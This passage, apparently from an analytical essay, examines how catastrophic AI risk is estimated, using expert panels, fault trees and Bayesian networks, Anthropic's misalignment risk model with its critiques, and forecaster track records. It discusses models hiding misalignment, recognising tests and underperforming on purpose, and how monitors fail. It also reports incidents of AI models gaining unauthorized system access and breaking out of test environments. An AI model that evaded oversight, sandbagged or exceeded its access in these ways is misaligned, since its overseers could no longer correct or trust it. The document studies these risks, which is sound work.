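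In April and May 2023 the institute brought together people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a "skeptical" group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and a "concerned" group of eleven domain experts. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median was 0.10% and the concerned group's was 25%, a 250-fold difference.

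The participants then spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Afterward, the skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, still a factor of almost 170 apart. Some of the change had nothing to do with the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

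Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree much about whether powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how soon AI would far surpass humans in *every* relevant domain
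- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives much worse. A good part of the 250-fold gap therefore came from disagreement about timing and which outcomes count.

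The disagreement rested on different habits of reasoning. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. Forecasts that resolve within a few years can't settle this difference. One of the best test questions the participants found was whether an evaluation group such as METR would discover, before 2030, that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

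Track records also give no reason to believe one group over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions from the 2022 tournament.

### One limit, many panels

The hypothetical developer's trigger is a risk of 1% a year. The table converts the figures above to annual risks, assuming a constant rate, so that they can be compared with that trigger. It leaves out the 2023 survey of AI researchers because the survey's question had no end date.

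| Who answered | Harm | Stated risk | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.002% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% by 2030 | 0.2% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 20% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 25% by 2100 | 0.4% |
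| Delphi panel, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | 21.5% by late 2030 | 4.7% |

Only the Delphi panel's figure would set off the trigger, and it would do so easily. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome in five years, which is just over 1% a year. A developer that used this panel and this definition with a 1% limit would have to shift its research at once and could probably never shift it back.

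Agreeing on the definition of harm would narrow the range a good deal, but the skeptics and the concerned group used the same definition and their estimates still differed almost 170-fold. A constant annual rate is also misleading for the concerned group, because its members expected most of the danger well before 2100. If their whole 20% fell before 2045, the year by which they expected AI to displace humans, the risk would be about 1% a year. A developer whose trigger is 1% a year may therefore have to act now if it uses the concerned group's estimate. If it uses the skeptics' estimate, it carries on as before, because that estimate wouldn't reach the trigger even if all the risk fell in a single year.

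Including equal numbers from each group doesn't remove the problem. If 11 people give answers well below 1% and 11 give answers well above it, the median falls between the two groups, in a range that nobody chose. Adding one more skeptic lowers the median to the highest skeptical answer, and adding one more concerned expert raises it to the lowest concerned answer, so the choice of one participant determines whether the trigger fires.

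So a rule that relies on a panel has to specify in advance who will choose the members and from what pool, and the developer shouldn't choose them. The organizers should publish every individual answer so that outsiders can see when the result depends on one or two people. Keeping the same members and question wording between rounds would also help. If the median then rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, members have changed their minds, which is worth knowing even when nobody can say which level is correct.

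People also disagree less about what to do than their probability estimates suggest. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The organizers of a panel could therefore also ask its members whether, given everything they know, the developer should now move researchers and computing power to safety.

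## Estimates from models of how the harm would happen

To build a risk model, researchers break the harm into steps, give each step a probability, and combine the probabilities into one figure. Critics can see these judgments from the start and dispute a single step. A panelist's estimate of a 3% risk of catastrophe also depends on dozens of smaller judgments, but nobody else can see them. The skeptics and the concerned group needed eight weeks to find out which of those judgments they disagreed on.

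The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that researchers don't agree on what it means.

### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next. For example, a company's AI agents might try to switch off a security control ten times a year. Access restrictions stop 90% of the attempts, monitoring software catches 80% of those that get through, and staff repair the damage in half of the remaining cases. Each safeguard adds a fork to the tree, with one branch for success and one for failure. The analyst multiplies along the branch where every safeguard fails: 10 ×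 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 unrepaired failures a year, or an average of one every ten years.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its causes. Suppose the harm is that an agent's attempt succeeds without anyone noticing. This requires the access restrictions to fail (10%) *and* the monitor to miss the attempt. The monitor can miss it because it is off (5%) *or* because it misclassifies what the agent did (16%). Either cause is enough, so their probabilities roughly add, and the monitor misses about 20% of attempts. The harm requires both the restrictions and the monitor to fail, so those probabilities multiply, giving 10% × 20% = 2%.

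Multiplying 10% by 20% is correct only if the two failures are independent. A single faulty configuration might both allow access and disable the monitor. If that happens in 1% of attempts, the chance of an unnoticed success rises from 2% to about 3%. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the harm, and usually start by fixing any set that contains only one failure.

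A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Here the faulty configuration would have arrows to both the access restrictions and the monitor. When someone enters a new fact, the network recalculates the probability of every variable. If engineers learn that an attempt got past the access restrictions, the probability of a faulty configuration rises from 1% to 9%, and the probability that the monitor also missed the attempt rises from 21% to 27%. An event tree could include the 27% too, but an analyst would have to enter it by hand.

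The drawback of these models is that somebody has to supply many probabilities. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 entries, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as one of the method's main limits.

### Where the numbers come from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees in 1975, in a study of nuclear reactors. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues explain why this approach doesn't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates. But a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. They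 write that, for a traditional assessor, this is like modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

In the adapted method, assessors start with the AI system rather than a list of familiar disasters. They go through its capabilities, areas of knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask what harm each might lead to. They trace every hazard forward from a feature of the system to a harm, and back from the harm to the features it would require. Then they estimate the hazard's likelihood and severity and record the evidence and assumptions behind both. A workbook combines the results into a report card with an overall estimate of absolute risk.

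The evidence comes from tests of the system, inspection of its internals, the record of comparable systems already in use, and red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. None of these directly measures the likelihood of a catastrophe, so an assessor has to use the evidence to place that likelihood in a band, such as an order of magnitude, guided by reference examples. Wisakanto and colleagues chose bands because a precise figure would need the kind of data that insurers have about car crashes.

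Probability bands let assessors report honestly what they know, but they are hard to use as a trigger. Suppose an assessor finds ten separate paths to catastrophe and puts each between 0.1% and 1% a year. The total is then between about 1% and 10%, which sets off a 1% trigger even though no single path was rated above 1%. If she had described the same dangers as three broader paths, she might well have put each in the same band. The total would then be between about 0.3% and 3%, and it would be unclear whether the developer had to act. A rule that relies on this method has to specify how finely assessors divide the paths.

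Cybercrime is a better test for risk modeling because attacks happen every day. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes Bayesian networks for this domain. It first reviews the cyber thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and finds most of them only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. Google's, for example, refers to "sufficient uplift" for high-impact attacks. But the startup Magic set one of its limits at a tenfold drop in what it costs a malicious expert to discover a new software flaw, a quantity that could be entered in a Bayesian network.

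The white paper's case study is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. It separates the effects of AI into more realistic messages, better tailoring to the victim, automated infrastructure, and greater volume. It also includes the countermeasures that AI makes possible. Benchmarks, red-teaming and other evaluations supply the probabilities for what the AI system can do. The white paper calls for analysis of the threat landscape and assessments of impact to estimate how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

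The table is a much smaller, invented version, with a plausible source for each number.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per year | 1 million | 3 million | Email providers' records |
| Messages that pass the filter | 5% | 3% | Tests of filters |
| Recipients who give up a password | 2% | 4% | Trials with volunteers |
| Stolen passwords that lead to a serious breach | 0.5% | 0.5% | Investigations of past breaches |
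| **Serious breaches per year** | **5** | **18** | Product of the rows above |

A test of the AI's persuasiveness would cover only the third row, where the success rate doubles. Breaches rise 3.6-fold because attackers also send three times as many messages, and better filters offset only part of the increase.

Even good inputs to these models go out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, directed an AI coding agent throughout a month-long extortion of 17 organizations. By November of that year, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. A January estimate of how much skilled labor an attack requires would have needed revising by December. The white paper does not propose a definitive threshold, even for phishing.

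### Five steps, each uncertain by a factor of three

There is far less data on catastrophes than on phishing, so each input is less certain, and the uncertainties multiply along with the probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps in a row, and the assessor's middle estimate for each is 30%. The product is 0.24% a year, well below a 1% trigger. But she thinks each estimate could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, which gives a range of 10% to 90%. The risk would be 59% a year if all five values were 90%, and 0.001% if all five were 10%. In both cases her product would be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

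If the errors are independent, some of them cancel. The typical error is then a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, because the exponent grows with the square root of the number of steps. The range is still 0.02% to 2.8%, which includes the trigger.

To see the whole spread, suppose each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Five steps then have 32 possible combinations.

| Steps that are really 90% | Combinations | Annual risk |
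|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.009% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 59% |

The risk is below 1% in 26 of the 32 combinations, but a few combinations are so much worse than the rest that the average is 3.1%, thirteen times the assessor's 0.24%. Since she can't tell which combination is correct, she should act on the average. By multiplying middle values, she understated the risk implied by her own views and got a figure below the trigger, although the average is above it.

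She can fix this by multiplying the steps' averages, which are each 50%. A more general remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, combines the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Cybersecurity analysts have used it for years in a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk.

Neither remedy works if the errors have a common cause and the assessor doesn't allow for it. Suppose all five estimates depend on one belief. If the belief is right, each step has a 10% probability, and if it is wrong, each has a 90% probability. If the belief is equally likely to be right or wrong, the average overall risk is 30%. The same five middle estimates can therefore give a risk of 0.24%, 3.1% or 30%, depending on how the assessor combines them and whether one mistake could affect them all.

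### The risk model in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic rates the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that remains after safeguards as "low", based on a risk model with many steps. It excludes honest mistakes and roughly defines a misaligned computation as one inside a model that could affect the model's output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

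Anthropic first separates out two parts of the expected harm and argues that both are small. One is harm from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. The other is harm by any route outside a list of eight, which includes sabotaging safety research, tampering with future models, escaping oversight and undermining governments.

It splits what remains by whether the misalignment is known, meaning that Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It splits the unknown kind again. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that testers would expect to run into it. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Each of the three resulting types contributes

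risk = P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. Anthropic fills in the formula with words.

| Type of misalignment | P | H | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (rated with H) | Low (rated with P) | Low |

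The first P is high because Anthropic has seen its models misbehave. It considers the behavior it has seen far from catastrophic.

Multiplying words such as "low" requires first deciding what probabilities they stand for. If "low" means one in ten, multiplying two lows gives one in a hundred, but if it means one in a hundred, the result is one in ten thousand. Mowshowitz remarks that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so the conclusion depends partly on intuition.

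The overall rating doesn't follow automatically from the ratings of the parts either. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Yet it also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and Mowshowitz notes that the total can't be lower than that because it includes this risk. He adds that elsewhere in the report, Anthropic retrospectively raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low". He would lean toward "medium" himself.

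### How much depends on models being unable to hide

The first of Anthropic's eight numbered claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately evade the company's oversight by planning and acting without leaving evidence that staff or monitoring software would catch. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of what they wrote, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

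This claim is not a separate term in the formula, but it supports most of the entries. Anthropic infers that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely partly because earlier models showed no sign of it. It infers that safeguards would probably prevent harm partly because a misbehaving model would get caught. Both inferences assume that Anthropic would have seen the evidence if there had been any.

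An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a model has a serious hidden misalignment, and then the testers find nothing. If models can't hide misalignment from the tests, the tests would have caught a real problem 95% of the time, and the probability falls to 1.2%. If models can hide it, the tests would have caught it only 10% of the time, and the probability falls only to 18%. An assessor who initially gives a 10% chance that models can hide misalignment ends up at 3.3%, and two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that they can.

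Anthropic acknowledges this dependence and says that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. It also lists four limitations of its analysis: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, models may recognize tests more often than it believes, context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and capabilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow. The first three are all ways testers could miss a danger, so if Anthropic is too optimistic about one, it is probably too optimistic about the others. The errors in this risk model are therefore unlikely to cancel out as independent errors do.

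The same problem affects the argument that a misbehaving model would get caught. Anthropic reasons, in what is effectively an event tree, that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that many of them would be monitored, that someone would detect at least one, and that the company would then step in. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. But if the 10% is the chance that monitoring can recognize this kind of misbehavior at all, the chance of catching at least one attempt stays at 10% however many the model makes.

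Later incidents provide some evidence on whether Anthropic would notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

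These incidents don't refute the claim about covert capabilities, since behavior can go unnoticed without being hidden if nobody is looking for it. But they do weaken the inference that nothing happened because nothing was seen, which requires both that models can't hide what they do and that somebody looks in the right place in time. In Anthropic's favor, it later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. However, that search began by selecting transcripts with signs of internet access, so it is much better evidence about this kind of incident than about others.

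### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz accepts much of the argument. He thinks Anthropic is probably right, for now, that its models lack strong covert capabilities, and he agrees that pervasive misalignment would probably have been detected. But he had expected stronger arguments, and reading these made him modestly less confident that the risk is low.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an "accounting identity". He is right, because every misalignment is either known or unknown and either pervasive or context-dependent, so the parts must add up to the total whatever the size of the risk. The same is true of the branches in a reactor's event tree, and a breakdown is useful if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know how anyone would sum the harm from individual computations, and Anthropic's use of words instead of numbers suggests that it doesn't know either.

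Two of his objections concern the tests. The first is that the evidence that models can't act covertly comes from evaluations, and a model that could act covertly might recognize one and deliberately underperform. He grants that techniques for reading a model's internal states give some reassurance. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind, because the triggering context could be the model's confidence that it is not being tested, or that it has a lot to gain. Such a model would pass every test but misbehave when the stakes were highest.

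He rejects Anthropic's sixth claim, that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it despite its breadth, and so is badly placed to contain it. In the formula, U must therefore be the fraction left unmitigated when detection has failed, which is higher than the fraction in ordinary conditions. Anthropic made some allowance for this, since it is more confident in its safeguards against the other two types. The dispute is about whether that allowance is big enough, and the report has no number that could settle it.

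Mowshowitz's most damaging objection is to the seventh claim, that the list of eight routes is sufficient. Anthropic listed the routes it had thought of and explained why each was under control, which is little evidence about any route it hadn't thought of. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a system on the examples its designers worked from. He also cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Much of the damage, including to the company's training process, was incidental to what the models were trying to do, while Anthropic's threat model centers on deliberate harm. If a route is missing, the total is too low, however carefully Anthropic assesses the other eight.

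Finally, he doubts that Anthropic can set aside engineered misalignment as easily as it does. Somebody could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and get a result far worse than they intended, even if, as Anthropic argues in part, hardly anyone would want to cause a catastrophe.

Outside reviewers can test only some of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but not whether the description is accurate. For its later review of the section on automated research, METR received extensive non-public data.

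### Whether the result could cross a line

If Anthropic's words were replaced with numbers, the formula would produce a figure to compare with a 1% limit. Suppose the assessor who arrived at 3.3% for hidden misalignment thinks that such misalignment, where it exists, has a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe within the year. Her estimate of annual risk is then 1.0%, right at the limit. A colleague who is sure that models can't hide misalignment gets 0.4%, and one who is sure that they can gets 5.5%. All three agree on every other input, so their beliefs about whether models can hide misalignment determine whether the developer has to move its researchers.

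A panel would have produced the same disagreement, but its members might not have known its source. With the risk model, they can see that research on whether models can act covertly would do the most to settle it, so a developer that wants to increase its safety share knows where to put some of the extra chips. The developer could also monitor models' ability to act covertly, because an unexpected jump in a model's ability to reason without writing anything down is much easier to observe than a change in the annual risk from 0.8% to 1.2%.

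Risk models are also more reliable for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute level. In the five-step example, the risk could be anywhere from 0.001% to 59%. If extra safety research halved the probability of one step and left the other four unchanged, it would halve the total risk, whatever that total was. An assessor can therefore have reasonable grounds for saying that devoting a higher share of research to safety would halve the risk, while having no idea whether the risk is above 1%. A trigger set at a fixed level of risk depends on judging whether the risk is above that level, which is the judgment these models support least.

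## Whether the estimates can be checked for accuracy

An assessor who puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.8% doesn't get the feedback that a weather forecaster does. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts, anyone with the records can judge how accurate she is. A developer that decides not to move researchers to safety work because 0.8% is below its limit also lacks this feedback.

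### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that those she rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. She can be well calibrated without knowing much, by giving the average rate for every event, so researchers usually also calculate a Brier score, which rewards giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

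Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, five of which happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% for all ten | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 20% for the rest, of which one happens | Yes | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% and 0% for the same two groups as Ben | No | 0.20 |

Ben scores better than Ana because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Carla sorts the events exactly as he does, but she is overconfident, so her two misses worsen her score a lot. The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets her best expected score by saying 30%.

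### One event, and perhaps nobody to score it

Suppose three assessors put next year's risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores are 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01, so the lowest estimate has the best score. Even if the true risk were 10%, this would happen nine times out of ten. Only a catastrophe could correct the ranking, and human extinction would leave nobody to calculate the scores. After a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could calculate them, but too late for the developer to use them.

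Scoring normally gives forecasters an incentive to be honest, because anyone who understates a risk scores very badly if the event happens. If nobody ever scores that outcome, a forecaster's best strategy is to say the risk is zero. A developer that promoted its assessors based on their accuracy so far would therefore promote those who gave low estimates.

Pooling several years of estimates does very little to show whether they are accurate. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% if the risk is 1% a year and 99% if it is 0.1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance after those ten years.

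### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Engineers can sometimes test a device often enough to show that it rarely fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, an engineer needs enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/p trials. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact number is 29,956. If one trial fails, she needs about 47,000 in total.

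If each trial is a year and the risk is 1% a year, the formula gives 299 years without a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators can at least compare predicted accidents with decades of records from hundreds of reactors.

AI developers can quickly run 30,000 tests of an agent, but even if it passes them all, its failure rate could still be just under 1 in 10,000. If a company's agents carry out 10 million sensitive tasks a year, any of which could in principle go catastrophically wrong, that rate would allow almost 1,000 catastrophes a year. Keeping the risk of a catastrophe to 1% a year requires a failure rate of 1 in a billion per task. Showing that would take 3 billion tests without a failure, equal to 300 years of the company's normal use.

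The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Every test runs the same model, so if that model misbehaves only when it has strong evidence that it is not being tested, 3 billion tests would reveal no more than a single test would.

### What researchers can check instead

Jackson and colleagues note that insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but a model of AI catastrophe exists to help people avoid the events that would validate it. Their workshop identified some partial checks, such as testing single steps of a risk model. In the invented phishing example, AI raised the share of people who gave up a password from 2% to 4%. A randomized trial with about 1,100 volunteers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But no comparable trial can show how often a stolen pathogen design leads to a pandemic.

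Another check is sensitivity analysis, which varies each input to see how much the result changes. If doubling an input barely changes the total, an error in that input matters little. This helps the assessor decide which inputs need more work, but it doesn't show whether the model is accurate. Backtesting, or running the model on past years and comparing the results with what happened, requires good records. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part, and as AI becomes part of ordinary work, it gets harder to find out what attackers would achieve without it.

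Forecasts of smaller events can also serve as a check. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey put the chance of the smaller disaster, which would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62% by 2050. If it does happen, they see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so this forecast may be tested within a decade. LEAP's forecast of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 ($25 billion if AI progresses slowly, $31 billion if it progresses rapidly) can be checked much sooner.

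Even these questions can exclude events they were meant to cover. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Forecasters' record on AI

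A more common substitute is to judge the forecasters by their record on questions that resolve within a few years. Those who are consistently right may deserve more trust on the question of catastrophic risk, which can't be scored. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly designed to test this idea. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes the results.

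AI had progressed much faster than the participants expected. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks test mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. At the Olympiad, AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
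|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Treated as four yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, while Ana's constant 50% would have scored 0.25. This comparison is too harsh on the forecasters, because the four outcomes probably have a common cause. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have missed all four, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four. The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they were not biased toward slow change in general. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million from superforecasters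 and 0.60 million from experts.

An error in forecasting how fast AI will progress causes an error in the risk estimate. The combined estimate from LEAP's two scenarios, about 0.3% by 2030, assumed a 25% chance of rapid progress. If the correct probability was 60%, the estimate should have been about 0.6%.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one member's estimate, at least on ordinary questions.

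The most important result for a trigger is that panelists' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks. None of the correlations was statistically significant. A developer therefore can't settle the dispute between worried and unworried panelists by giving more weight to those with the better record. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a relationship, but the next batch doesn't resolve until 2030. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

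### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so they could in principle supply a risk estimate every week. Their forecasting has improved quickly. In a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus from January to April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 events. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better, the ten best bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from the bot team's −20.03 a year earlier.

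Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap shrank to 0.26 points in the next round. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Pooling more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Other comparisons give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place on August 20 in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that was still under way. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, the best AI systems score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. It explains that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and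 one who always said 50% would score 50. Both the AI and superforecaster scores are therefore closer to 50 than to 100. The two reference scores are consistent with an index of 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10.

The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it calls its sample small. The Metaculus results are better evidence because both teams answered the same questions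 at the same time.

### Whether the skill carries over

The Metaculus questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Forecasters could extrapolate from the recent past, and the answers would be known within months. Estimating catastrophic risk differs from answering these questions in several ways.

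One difficulty is that the probabilities are much smaller. Suppose the true chance of each event on a long list is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% has an expected score of 0.00998. The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, but the expected score is only 0.00008 worse. Even with a direct count, rejecting 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 questions with no events. A tournament of 99 questions therefore can't test the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which matters to a developer with a 1% trigger.

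Tournaments also reward giving extra weight to the status quo, a habit the skeptics and the concerned group disagreed about. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters do this because the world changes slowly most of the time. The advice is sound for most questions, and the success of the no-change algorithm in 2022 supports it. But that algorithm would predict no catastrophe even in a year when one occurred.

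A trigger also needs a conditional forecast of the risk if the present allocation of research continues. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute finding from about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Estimating how much a shift of research would lower the risk is harder still, because forecasters must separate the effect of the shift from the effects of whatever caused it. The institute is measuring that skill with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Researchers can't rerun real events this way, so the results will show how much worse forecasters do on causal questions, but not whether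 a particular estimate of AI risk is right.

Forecasters are generally skilled, but they have been less accurate about AI progress. Alexander writes that the best humans and AI systems have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. He adds that some experts don't think this is a real anomaly.

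Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem that using AI forecasters is circular, because the system estimating the danger is of the same kind as the system being assessed. If a model has a hidden flaw that makes it understate risks from AI, another model with similar training may share it, and there is no record of past catastrophes to reveal the error. AI forecasters are good enough to update the inputs of a risk model, such as next year's cybercrime losses, but their tournament scores don't justify letting them set the final risk estimate.

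### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

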